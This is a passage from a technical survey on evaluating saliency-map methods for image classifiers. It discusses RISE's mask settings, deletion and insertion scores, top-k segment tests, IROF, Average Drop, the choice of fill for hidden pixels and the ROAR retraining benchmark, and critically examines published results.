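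A keep probability of $p=0.5$ is a compromise. In the example where either A or B is enough, the gap between relevant and irrelevant segments is $0.8(1-p)^2$. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 shrinks the gap from 0.2 to 0.008, because A or B is then almost always visible and C and D score almost as high as they do. Lowering $p$ widens the gap, but if A and B must both be visible, the gap is $0.8p(1-p)$, which is largest at 0.5. Sakowicz compared keep probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5 on 200 ImageNet photographs. With a 49-cell grid, RISE's deletion score was better at 0.25 (0.0939 against 0.0985) and its insertion score was better at 0.5 (0.6575 against 0.6476).

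Irrelevant regions pick up credit from their neighbours, which Sakowicz calls "saliency misattribution". Sakowicz writes that it diminishes as the number of masks grows, but this is true only of the uneven part, which looks like noise in the map. The constant part stays however many masks RISE uses, as the 0.7 for C and D shows. Regions with evidence for a rival class can fall below this background level. In Sakowicz's picture of a dog and a cat, the cat's region got a low score for "dog" because showing the cat moved softmax probability away from "dog".

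### How many masks are enough?

In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by experiment, using 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. The error of a random average is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many masks. With 32 masks, the estimate for segment C in the example has a standard deviation of about 0.15, nearly as large as the 0.2 difference between C and A. With 4,000 masks, the standard deviation is about 0.014. RISE divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel, and dividing by the actual number instead would reduce that standard deviation to about 0.008.

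*GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, includes a check of how well RISE maps from independent sets of masks agree. The mean correlation was only 0.06 with 32 masks and rose to 0.68 with 1,024. The check covered just nine cases, and the tool's developers call it preliminary. Even so, a correlation of 0.68 between two maps of the same prediction suggests that more masks are needed.

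Adding more masks brings diminishing returns, however. For the 142 photographs with a single object in Sakowicz's set of 200, RISE's insertion score rose from 0.6158 with 100 masks to 0.6611 with 1,000, but only to 0.6704 with 4,000. Sakowicz estimates that a coarse grid needs around 300 masks, while a fine grid, which gives more detail, needs thousands or tens of thousands.

### The 2018 results

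Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on the ImageNet validation photographs.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 ± 0.0005 | 0.0980 ± 0.0025 | 0.7267 ± 0.0006 | 0.6663 ± 0.0014 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

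RISE had the lowest deletion scores and the highest insertion scores, beating Grad-CAM without using the network's internals. Most of its leads are far larger than the variation between its three runs, but on VGG16 its deletion score is only 0.0034 lower than LIME's, little more than one standard deviation.

LIME also ran the model only 1,000 times per image, while RISE ran it 4,000 or 8,000 times, so the table doesn't show which would score better with the same number of runs. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that RISE requires heavy computation and that some of its maps are noisy, especially when objects in the image vary in size.

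These scores aren't reliably comparable with those in other papers. Sakowicz reran RISE with the original settings on all 50,000 validation photographs and got 0.0988 for deletion and 0.6582 for insertion on ResNet50. The insertion score is about 9% lower than the published one. He ruled out his reduced numerical precision and his evaluation code as causes but never found the reason. His insertion score would put RISE last in the 2018 table, behind even the sliding window. If researchers copy rival methods' scores from an older paper, their new method could win or lose by that much for reasons unrelated to its maps.

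### Which part of the method earns the score?

The 2018 table compares complete methods. RISE and LIME differ in their segments, the softness of their masks, the number of samples and the formula that turns class scores into importance, and any of these differences could explain the result. Pihlgren and Främling separated the methods into components and recombined them into more than 300 pipelines. They ran each pipeline on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, with the convolutional networks AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

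They varied the following parts:

- **Segments and smoothing:** a 7×7 grid with bilinear smoothing, the same grid with Gaussian blur, or 49 superpixels with Gaussian blur.
- **Sampling:** hide one segment at a time, show one at a time, hide each segment at random with probability 0.5, or use "entropic" sampling, which starts with masks that hide almost nothing or almost everything and works inwards.
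- **Formula:** RISE's mean, LIME's linear fit, prediction difference analysis (PDA, the original class score minus the mean score when the segment is hidden), SHAP (a linear fit weighted so that it approaches the Shapley value, another way of dividing credit in game theory), or contextual importance and utility (CIU), which they tried only with one segment at a time.
- **Detail:** one score per segment, or one per pixel, which averages the segments' scores according to how strongly each segment's soft mask covers the pixel.

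The table gives their symmetric relevance gain in percent, where higher is better.

| Sampling | Samples | RISE | PDA | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one | up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Show one | up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Random | 50 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Random | 400 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| Random | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 |
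| Entropic | 4,000 or 8,000 | 17.8 | 14.7 | 18.2 | 18.8 |

With thousands of random masks, the choice among these four formulas changes the score by less than two points, and LIME's formula scores slightly higher than RISE's. The choice of sampling matters far more. Random masks beat entropic ones by 5 to 11 points for the same amount of compute, and RISE's formula does better with 50 random masks than with one segment at a time. Entropic sampling probably does badly because there are many ways to choose a few segments out of 49. Even with 8,000 samples, every mask hides at most three segments or shows at most three, so the model receives almost the whole picture or almost none of it.

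The formula matters when there are few samples. LIME and SHAP drop sharply to 6.8 with 50 random masks, which is unsurprising because they must fit 49 weights and a starting value to only 50 observations.

Pihlgren and Främling conclude that segmentation and smoothing matter more than the formula. Their results support this less strongly than their finding about sampling. Replacing the blurred grid with superpixels raised RISE's formula from 15.8 to 18.0 with one score per segment, but only from 17.8 to 18.8 with one score per pixel. With segments and detail held fixed, the formulas (excluding CIU) differed by 0.9 to 1.4 points, which is about as much as the smaller of those gains. These figures also average over the sampling schemes, including some in which all the formulas necessarily produce the same ranking, so they understate how much the formulas differ with random masks.

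Smoothing is harder to assess because every pipeline used soft masks. Spreading the segments' scores over pixels improved the results in all combinations, for example from 15.9 to 17.6 for RISE's formula on the original grid. But the experiment could not test whether soft edges also help the model respond sensibly, and it left out RISE's random shift, which does not work with the other formulas.

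In this study, superpixels beat the grid with every formula, including LIME's (17.4 against 15.0 with one score per segment). This weakens Petsiuk and colleagues' explanation that superpixels caused LIME's weaker results in 2018. These superpixels had blurred edges, so hard edges could still explain those results. A more likely cause is the budget of 1,000 samples, or some combination of that budget and hard edges.

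*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a neutral control, with 4,000 masks on an 8×8 grid, on the reasoning that a method designed for a particular network gains nothing from access to the network's internals if it scores no better than RISE. However, RISE's own score depends on its masks, so a method that beats it may do so only with those mask settings.

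### Irregular masks

Sakowicz tested the shape of the masks more directly. His method, VRISE, scatters random points over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest point, which divides it into irregular polygons called Voronoi cells. VRISE hides these cells instead of grid squares and blurs their edges. It needs no random shift because it draws its masks from many different sets of cells.

The polygons slightly improved deletion and insertion scores on the full ImageNet validation set, in a test with 49 cells, 1,000 sets of cells, and blur matched as closely as possible to RISE's. On ResNet50, deletion improved from 0.0988 to 0.0917 and insertion from 0.6582 to 0.6659. VGG16 showed similar gains. However, pointing game accuracy on ResNet50 fell from 87.3% to 86.0%. Sakowicz concludes that Voronoi cells alone are not enough to improve results significantly in every case.

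Shape mattered more when the pieces were large, because small squares can follow an object's outline well enough. In the 200-photograph experiment with a keep probability of 0.5, polygons improved the deletion score from 0.1257 to 0.1091 with 16 pieces, but only from 0.0928 to 0.0904 with 81.

VRISE also excludes masks that hide everything or nothing, since these carry no information about location. With a 3×3 grid and a keep probability of 0.1, about 38% of masks would hide the whole image. With the 2018 settings, the chance is less than one in a hundred trillion, so the original RISE doesn't need to exclude such masks.

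*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes Transformer Input Sampling, a method for vision transformers that samples subsets of tokens (the units into which a transformer divides its input) instead of masking pixels.

### Cutting the cost

RISE spends as much effort on an empty patch of sky as on the object. Cooper and colleagues tried to avoid this with hierarchical perturbation, or HiPe, which searches from coarse to fine:

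1. Divide the image into large, overlapping blocks.
2. Replace one block at a time with its own average colour, and add any fall in the class score to the map. Ignore rises.
3. Find the midpoint between the lowest and highest values in the map so far, and discard regions that stay below it.
4. Halve the size of the blocks and repeat on what remains, until the blocks reach a minimum size or no region is left.

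With ResNet50 on a consumer graphics card, HiPe took just under a second per image, against 24 to 26 seconds for RISE. On 1,000 samples from COCO, HiPe did better than RISE on insertion (0.68 against 0.65) and worse on deletion (0.43 against 0.40), with the same pattern on PASCAL VOC. RISE also did better in the pointing game, by one point on COCO and about three on PASCAL VOC. Cooper and colleagues describe HiPe's maps as comparable or superior, and "comparable" seems the fairer word. Comparable maps are good enough for scans of whole microscope slides, where thousands of runs per map may be impractical.

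They also tried enlarging the masks with bilinear interpolation, as RISE does, which slightly reduced HiPe's performance. They suspect that people like soft masks mainly because the results look nicer. This test compares soft and hard edges directly, which Pihlgren and Främling's pipelines did not, but HiPe hides one block at a time, so the result may not carry over to random masks.

HiPe is fast, but Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that, like the sliding window, it misses cases where two separate regions have a larger effect together than the sum of their individual effects. RISE can detect these cases with enough masks. If A and B in the four-segment example are too far apart for one block to cover both, every block leaves the class score at 0.9 and the map stays blank. HiPe doesn't save much time in that case either, because it can't rule out any region without differences in the map.

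## How is the most influential segment tested?

Deletion and insertion scores depend on the whole ranking, but people who read a saliency map mostly look at its few brightest areas. Several tests check only those areas, usually in these steps:

1. Divide the image into segments $R_1, \dots, R_d$. A common choice is SLIC, an algorithm that produces superpixels of roughly equal size.
2. Average the saliency map $s$ within each segment: $\bar{s}_j = \frac{1}{|R_j|}\sum_{p \in R_j} s(p)$.
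3. Take the $k$ segments with the highest averages (the top-k segments), where $k$ is often 1, 2 or 3.
4. Alter those segments, or keep them and hide everything else.
5. Run the model again and record the drop in class score, or whether the model's decision has changed.

The averaging in step 2 can understate a segment's importance. If 50 pixels in a 1,000-pixel segment score 1 and the rest score 0, the segment averages only 0.05, even if those 50 pixels determine the output. Summing the scores would avoid this but favour large segments.

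### Does the segment matter, or matter most?

Suppose hiding the top-scored segment lowers the class score from 0.9 to 0.6. That segment affects the model's output, but hiding another segment might have lowered the score to 0.2. A top-k test would miss this because it hides only the top-scored segments. To find the highest-impact segment, the evaluator has to hide every segment in turn and compare the drops.

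Testing every single segment takes little compute, since an image with 50 segments needs only 50 altered copies. Finding the highest-impact set of three takes 19,600 copies, one for each possible set. Most published tests compare several saliency methods on the same images instead of running this search. If one method's top segment causes a larger drop than another's, the second method has missed the highest-impact segment, though the first may have missed it too.

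Searching all the segments also gives some methods an unfair advantage. If a method builds its map by hiding one segment at a time, and the test uses the same segments and replacement values, the test only repeats the method's own calculation, so the method will always rank the highest-impact segment first.

### The Impact Score

Lin, Shafiee and colleagues (2019), in *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?*, proposed a simple pass-or-fail measure. Let $y_i$ be the model's decision on image $i$ and $z_i$ its confidence in that decision, and let $y_i'$ and $z_i'$ be the same quantities after removing the region that the explanation marks as critical. The Impact Score is the share of images that pass:

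$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i' \neq y_i \ \text{ or } \ z_i' \leq \tau z_i\,\right]$$

They set $\tau$ to 0.5, so an image passes if the decision changes or the model's confidence falls by at least half. A stricter version counts only changed decisions. They compared LIME, SHAP, Expected Gradients and GSInquire using ResNet-50 and 410 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. Expected Gradients uses gradients to approximate Shapley values, and GSInquire also uses the network's internals. The last column below is the difference between the two scores.

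| Method | Impact Score | Decision changed | Only confidence halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38.05% | 35.12% | 2.93% |
| SHAP | 44.15% | 40.24% | 3.91% |
| Expected Gradients | 51.22% | 47.80% | 3.42% |
| GSInquire | 76.10% | 50.73% | 25.37% |

GSInquire's large lead comes almost entirely from images where the decision stayed the same. On changed decisions, it beats Expected Gradients by about 3 points, or 12 images out of 410. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so this 3-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference.

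The comparison also has a conflict of interest. All six authors list an affiliation with the company DarwinAI, and two of them, Wong and Shafiee, co-wrote the paper they cite for GSInquire. The result may still be right, but the details of the set-up matter more when a test's designers also developed one of the methods being compared. Lin and colleagues report neither the size of the removed regions nor what replaced them. If GSInquire marked larger areas than the other methods, that alone could explain many of the halved confidences.

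### Impact Coverage and the planted patch

For a second experiment, Lin and colleagues placed an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to push the network towards a chosen wrong class, on the same photographs. They kept the images on which it worked. Since the patch caused the error, they knew roughly where a faithful map should point without asking anyone to draw a box. Impact Coverage is the average intersection over union between the patch $a_i$ and the marked region $c_i$:

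$$I_{\text{coverage}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|a_i \cap c_i|}{|a_i \cup c_i|}$$

Across five patch sizes, GSInquire scored between 13.9% and 20.0%, SHAP and Expected Gradients between 1.8% and 3.5%, and LIME between 0.4% and 1.5%. A low score may not mean a poor explanation, because the network may have relied on only part of the patch. A region that lies wholly inside the patch and covers a fifth of it scores 20%, but could still contain everything that caused the error.

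LIME's result is harder to excuse in this way, because removing its regions affected only about 10% of the images. But the exact Impact Scores in this experiment are unreliable. In all but one entry of the results table, the strict score is higher than the ordinary one. This is impossible under the definitions, since every changed decision counts towards both scores. The columns may have been swapped.

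### Segment tests on a deepfake detector

Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, followed the top-k procedure closely. They tested a detector that recognises four types of forged face, using 1,270 video frames of each type. Blacking out or blurring parts of a face can make such a detector behave unpredictably, so they instead made small changes to the pixels of the top segments, designed to mislead the detector, and checked whether it still recognised the forgery. The better a saliency method is at finding the segments that influence the detector, the more its accuracy should fall.

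The table shows the detector's accuracy on one forgery type, DeepFakes, where accuracy started at 0.978. SOBOL is an occlusion method that measures how much of the variation in the output each region accounts for.

| Method | Top segment altered | Top 2 altered | Top 3 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.735 | 0.440 | 0.245 |
| SOBOL | 0.750 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.781 | 0.644 | 0.571 |
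| SHAP | 0.813 | 0.609 | 0.450 |
| RISE | 0.877 | 0.766 | 0.686 |

LIME did best in 11 of the 12 combinations of forgery type and number of segments. The exception was FaceSwap with three segments, where SHAP narrowly beat it (0.543 against 0.559).

The procedure may have helped LIME, which directly scored the same segments the test used, about 50 SLIC superpixels. The other methods scored the image in their own units, and the evaluators then averaged their maps over segments that might cut across the highlighted areas. RISE, for instance, builds its map from a coarse grid unrelated to superpixels. With only the top segment altered, LIME led SOBOL by just 0.015, a difference that a better match between map and segments could easily produce.

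The results also lack a random baseline. Altering a randomly chosen segment of the face would presumably fool the detector some of the time, and without knowing how often, it is hard to judge how good 0.877 is. Fooling the detector by altering a segment also doesn't prove that the detector relied on that segment's original content, because the segment may be a place where the detector is easy to mislead.

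Tsigos and colleagues also report the drop in the detector's output, which they call "sufficiency". For LIME on the DeepFakes type, the drop was 0.195 for one segment, 0.408 for two and 0.539 for three. The name is unfortunate because "sufficiency" usually means that a region is enough on its own.

They also compared their procedure with an earlier one by Gowrisankar and Thing, which takes the map from the genuine version of the image and alters the corresponding places in the forged one. On the same 150 DeepFakes images, LIME ranked first of the five methods under the new procedure (accuracy 0.101) and last under the old one (0.367). SOBOL was best under the old procedure on three of the four forgery types. The new procedure is a more sensible test of why the detector called an image fake, because it uses the map for that decision. But the reversal shows that a method's rank means little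 without the details of the test.

The follow-up, *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris, 2025), changes how four of the methods make their maps. Instead of hiding a region with black, grey or blur, the modified versions replace it with the same region from a copy of the image that has been altered until the detector classifies it as real. For segments chosen using LIME, this lowered the detector's accuracy by a further 10.5 points on average and 18.5 points at most. RISE improved on two forgery types and got worse on the other two. With three segments on Face2Face forgeries, the detector's accuracy rose from 0.622 to 0.784, which is a worse result because a larger drop in accuracy indicates a better explanation. The change also raised LIME's computing time from 4.4 to 20.8 seconds per image.

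Tsigos and colleagues argue that making the map and testing it don't overlap, because the first step alters the whole image and the second alters only the top segments. This only partly separates the two steps, because both use the same kind of alteration and search for it in the same way. The modified maps therefore have an advantage in highlighting places that are sensitive to that alteration. Testing with a different alteration would show whether the improvement is more general.

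### Removing segments one after another

Choosing $k$ in advance is somewhat arbitrary. IROF (iterative removal of features) avoids the choice by removing every segment in order and summarising the curve. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, replace each segment with the mean colour of the dataset, divide the class scores by the original score, and take the area over the curve:

$$\text{IROF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{AOC}\left(\frac{f_c(x_n^{(l)})}{f_c(x_n^{(0)})}\right)_{l=0}^{L}$$

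Here $x_n^{(l)}$ is image $n$ with its top $l$ segments removed. A higher score is better. In the four-segment example, the ranking A, B, C, D scores 0.56; A, C, B, D scores 0.33; and C, D, A, B scores 0.11. A random order scores 0.26.

IROF is thus similar to a deletion score that removes segments instead of pixels, but the two metrics can rank maps differently. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) explains that a map highlighting a few pixels to which the network is extremely sensitive can do very well on deletion and badly on IROF, while a map highlighting the right regions can do the opposite.

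Rieger and Hansen checked whether their test, IROF, could distinguish a real saliency map from chance. On 40 images, they removed either the top 10% of segments according to a simple gradient map or a random 10%, and compared the results with a paired t-test. IROF gave a p-value of 0.0000036, compared with 0.04 when they removed the same amount of the image as individual pixels and 0.009 with the square regions of Samek and colleagues. So segments made the test much more sensitive, at least when the removed areas were filled with the mean colour. When they were filled with black, IROF's p-value was 0.12, which does not distinguish the map from chance, although the paper's caption puts every p-value below 0.05.

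They also included a Sobel filter, which marks edges in the image without using the network. On ImageNet, every method except LIME beat it on all five networks. On photographs of skin lesions, the filter scored 30.3 and beat Integrated Gradients (29.2), the simple gradient map (25.7) and LIME (23.2). All three methods beat random removal (19.2), so they would have looked adequate if that had been the only baseline. The filter probably does well because the edge of a lesion strongly affects the network's output. This makes it a demanding baseline, but evaluators should still want a saliency map based on the network to beat it.

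### Keeping only the marked region

Other tests hide everything except the marked region. Average Drop comes from *Grad-CAM++* (2017). The evaluator multiplies the image by its saliency map, which darkens the unimportant parts, and measures the percentage of confidence lost. With $y$ as the class score for the full image and $o$ as the score for the darkened one, the loss for one image is

$$100 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\, y - o)}{y}$$

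Lower is better. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ had an Average Drop of 36.84% and Grad-CAM 46.56%. A companion measure counts how often confidence rises.

A map can get an excellent Average Drop score by keeping nearly the whole image visible. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021), where a lower score is better, demonstrates this with a deliberately useless map called Fake-CAM. It scored 0.15% on VGG-16, while the best genuine method in the comparison scored 26.13%. Not all papers use the name in the same way. In *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), a study of face recognition, Average Drop is the confidence lost when the important parts are darkened, so a higher score is better.

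Selvaraj, Veloso and Rosenthal (2018), in *Classifier-Based Evaluation of Image Feature Importance*, had already dealt with the problem of keeping everything. Their Simple Confidence Gain places the marked pixels on a blurred or blank copy of the image and measures how much of the lost class score they restore:

$$\text{SCG} = \frac{f_c(\text{marked pixels on the blank copy}) - f_c(\text{blank copy})}{f_c(\text{original}) - f_c(\text{blank copy})}$$

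Concise Confidence Gain divides this by the share of the image that the region covers. If the region isn't enough for a correct classification, the evaluator first enlarges it until it is, which penalizes the omission by increasing the divisor.

The four-segment example, in which the class score is 0.9 if A or B is visible and 0.1 otherwise, shows how these measures differ:

| Marked region | Class score with it hidden | Class score with only it visible | Average Drop | SCG | SCG divided by share of area |
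|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 1 | 2 |
| Whole image | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Average Drop gives A and the whole image the same perfect score. Dividing by area separates them.

However, area is a crude measure of how much a region reveals, since a patch of clear sky contains far less detail than a patch of leaves. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, therefore measure information by the size of the compressed image file. They start from a blurred image, sharpen the areas that the saliency map ranks highest, and run the model as the sharp area grows. Plotting the results against file size gives two curves, which *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes in detail. For both curves, the partly sharpened images are sorted into bins by information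 level. The accuracy information curve shows the share of correct classifications in each bin. The softmax information curve shows the median ratio of the class score to its value on the original image.

Sharpening a patch of sky adds almost nothing to the file size used in these curves, while sharpening foliage adds a lot. File size is a better measure than pixel count, but it reflects how hard the pixels are to compress rather than how useful they are to the classifier. If a network relies on foliage, the curves would therefore penalize a saliency map that faithfully highlights the leaves.

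### When larger regions win

Hiding a larger region usually does more damage, so the tests that hide a region have the opposite problem from Average Drop. *Reasoning with trees* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2024) introduced xAiTrees, a method whose results show how much region size can matter. xAiTrees divides an image into a hierarchy of nested regions, from small fragments to whole objects, hides each region above a minimum size, and combines the effects across levels into one map.

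To compare methods, the evaluators hid the parts with the top 25% of scores and counted how often the network's decision changed. (LIME selects its own region, so they hid that instead.) They then did the reverse, leaving only the marked parts visible. Here are the results for VGG-16 on 512 photographs of cats and dogs, with the best-performing version of xAiTrees:

| Method | Decision changed with region hidden | Decision changed with only region visible | Drop in output per hidden pixel |
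|---|---|---|---|
| Simple occlusion | 5% | 47% | 0.0046 |
| Grad-CAM | 7% | 51% | 0.0011 |
| LIME | 7% | 16% | 0.0009 |
| xAiTrees | 63% | 4% | 0.0009 |

xAiTrees does far better than the other methods on the first two measures, but not on the last column, which Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues call the Pixel Impact Rate. Per hidden pixel, it did no more damage than LIME and about a fifth as much as simple occlusion. So a large part of its advantage probably comes from marking more of the image. Taking the top 25% of scores doesn't keep the area constant, because a map can give many pixels similar scores. On the small images of CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM changed 47% of ResNet18's decisions, more than any version of xAiTrees in the comparison, but in most cases it had covered nearly the whole image.

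Dividing by area biases the metric toward small regions. It assumes that damage is proportional to the number of hidden pixels, so a tiny region with a modest effect can score higher than a larger one that contains all the evidence. The rate also varies widely between images. The version of xAiTrees with the highest average, 0.0052, had a standard deviation of 0.036, which suggests that a few very small regions dominate the mean.

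Comparing regions of equal area avoids the division. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) selected a superpixel, then took a region of the same size from the brightest part of each competing heat map. They ran hide and keep-only tests on 500 images each from ImageNet and a dataset of bird photographs, and repeated them with different numbers of superpixels. Class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, did best overall.

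The shape of a region can distort the result even when areas are equal. When Kenny and colleagues hid regions in ImageNet photographs, the superpixel methods did worse than random. Their explanation is that a blank superpixel still shows the outline of whatever it covers, while the random regions were smooth blobs that cut across outlines and disturbed the network more. Random superpixels would have been a fairer baseline. In the keep-only tests, the superpixel methods did not do worse than random.

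### The choice of segments

The highest-impact segment also depends on where the segment boundaries are, as the top-scored fish did in Sakowicz's goldfish photograph. Suppose a network can recognize a dog from either half of its face, but not when the whole face is hidden. If the segmentation splits the face in two, hiding one half at a time makes the most important part of the picture seem to have no impact.

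The number of segments varies considerably between published tests. Tsigos and colleagues used about 50, while *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* uses about 100. Rieger and Hansen found similar results with a second segmentation algorithm, Quickshift, but they call that check preliminary, and it doesn't show how changing the number of segments affects the results.

To make XRAI maps, Kapishnikov and colleagues segment each image six times, from fine to coarse, and pool all the segments so that no single set of boundaries decides the result. They also widen each segment by 5 pixels to include the edges of objects. The nested regions of xAiTrees serve a similar purpose. A test could also pool segments from several segmentations, but it would need more runs of the model, and the overlap would make "the top three" harder to interpret because all three may cover the same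 eye.

### Redundant evidence and minimal deletion sets

In the four-segment example, either A or B alone is enough to keep the class score at 0.9, so hiding any one segment leaves the score there. No single segment therefore matters most.

This probably happens often with ordinary photographs. Kenny and colleagues found that all the methods they tested did poorly when they hid a small region of an ImageNet picture, and they suggest that the network could still use the many other objects in the scene. A keep-only test solves half the problem, since it can show that A is enough but not that B would have done just as well.

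Hiding several segments together can reveal joint effects that hiding one segment misses. Hiding A and B lowers the score to 0.1, so a top-2 test gives full credit to the ranking A, B, C, D but none to A, C, B, D, even though that ranking also puts a useful segment first. The deepfake results may reflect such joint effects. Altering LIME's top segment lowered accuracy on the DeepFakes type by 0.243, and altering the next one as well lowered it by another 0.295. If the segments acted independently and LIME had ordered them correctly, the second drop should have been no larger than the first.

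An evaluator can look for a minimal deletion set, the smallest set of segments whose removal changes the decision, instead of fixing $k$. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) describes a similar goal for visual counterfactual explanations, which is to find the smallest region whose alteration changes the classification. If either A or B is enough for the network to reach its decision, the minimal deletion set is A and B together. If the network needs both, there are two such sets, A alone and B alone.

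Finding the smallest set can require trying every combination, and 50 segments have about $10^{15}$ of them. A shortcut is to hide the segment whose removal lowers the score most, then the next, and so on. This fails at the first step in the example, because hiding any single segment doesn't lower the score.

A more reliable method works backwards. It starts with every segment hidden, restores them one at a time, and hides a segment again if restoring it brings back the original decision. In the example, C and D can be restored without any effect, but restoring either A or B brings the score back to 0.9, so both stay hidden. The model runs once on the fully hidden image and then once per segment. If showing more of the image never lowers the class score, every segment in the resulting set is needed to change the decision, though a smaller set may exist elsewhere in the image.

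A minimal deletion set also gives a fairer way to evaluate a map. The evaluator hides segments in the map's order until the decision changes, then compares the number hidden with the size of the smallest set. If the decision changes when the score drops to 0.1, the ranking A, B, C, D requires hiding two segments, which is the minimum, while A, C, B, D requires three and C, D, A, B requires all four. This comparison puts the three rankings in a sensible order, whereas a top-1 test fails them all.

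## What should replace the hidden pixels?

Most image classifiers need a value for every pixel, so an evaluator who hides part of a picture has to replace it with something. The class score may then fall because the hidden part held evidence for the class, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. It may also fall because the altered picture is an out-of-distribution input, so unlike the training images that the network's output means little. A deletion curve shows only the combined effect.

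The replacement can also raise a score. Petsiuk and colleagues describe an insertion test that reveals pixels on a plain canvas. If the revealed area is oval, the classifier may confidently classify it as a balloon. The blurred canvas they chose for insertion makes this less likely, and it gave every method a higher score. For deletion they kept a constant value because they aimed to "fool the classifier as quickly as possible". This reason is questionable because a replacement value can lower the score quickly just by confusing the network, whether or not the map has found the right pixels.

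In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on untouched photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough evidence to classify most of the photographs, and the first network failed largely because it had never seen such images.

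### What each fill leaves visible

| Replacement | What it leaves visible | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black or another fixed colour | The outline of the hidden area | Hard edges and blank areas unlike the training images |
| Mean colour of the training images | The outline, usually with less contrast | The same, often in a milder form |
| Mean colour of each segment | Outlines and the coarse layout of colours | The picture stays recognisable |
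| Blur | Large shapes and colours | The network can fill in small patches |
| Random noise | The outline | Texture unlike any photograph |
| Patch from another training image | The outline, plus natural content from elsewhere | Evidence for a different class |
| Interpolation from neighbouring pixels | A smooth continuation of the surroundings | Isolated pixels come back almost unchanged |
| Generated fill | Plausible content with few visible seams | The generator may redraw the hidden evidence |

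Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, distinguish fills that depend on the visible part of the image from fills that don't. A patch from another photograph is an example of the second kind. It looks natural by itself but doesn't match its surroundings, and in their tests the network's confidence fell steeply with such patches.

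A generated fill depends on the visible part. Write $x_V$ for the visible pixels and $x_H$ for the hidden ones. If the fills follow the true distribution of $x_H$ given $x_V$, and the classifier's outputs are true probabilities, averaging over many fills gives

$$\int p(c \mid x_V, x_H)\, p(x_H \mid x_V)\, dx_H = p(c \mid x_V)$$

Filling the hidden pixels with a generative model estimates the probability of the class given only the visible pixels. This can make an important region look irrelevant. Suppose a network recognises cars by their wheels, and the evaluator hides the wheels. Given the rest of the car, a good generator will draw new wheels, and the score for "car" will barely change. The network did use the wheels, even though they added no information beyond what the bodywork implied.

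Filling each segment with its mean colour can hide too little, because a small segment is often nearly uniform in colour already. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, divided each of 100 ImageNet photographs into 5 to 40 superpixels and hid a growing number of them at random, repeating each step with 20 random patterns. They measured how far Inception v3's probability for the top class moved from its original value. They tried black, white, red, green, blue, pink, a random colour for each segment, and each segment's own mean colour. The first seven gave similar results. The mean colour changed the probability least, and the gap grew as the segments became more numerous and therefore smaller.

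In one photograph, the network recognised an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. When every segment but one was filled with its own mean colour, the probability was still 77%. When those segments were filled with black instead, it was 9%, so the mean colours had clearly preserved much of the information about the dog.

Sokol and Flach conclude that evaluators should avoid mean-colour fills. The dog example supports this, but the averages are harder to interpret, because a smaller change in probability could also mean that a fill confuses the network less. Papers use "the mean" for two different fills, and Sokol and Flach's advice applies only to filling each segment with its own mean colour. The mean colour of a whole dataset, which Hooker and colleagues used, is a single fixed colour, so it doesn't reproduce the layout of the picture.

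### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the out-of-distribution problem by training networks on the altered images. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of each image with the mean value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
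4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

The better the map, the more the accuracy should fall. The study tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs and trained five networks per setting, for a total of 1,350 training runs. For comparison, it also removed pixels at random and according to a Sobel edge filter.

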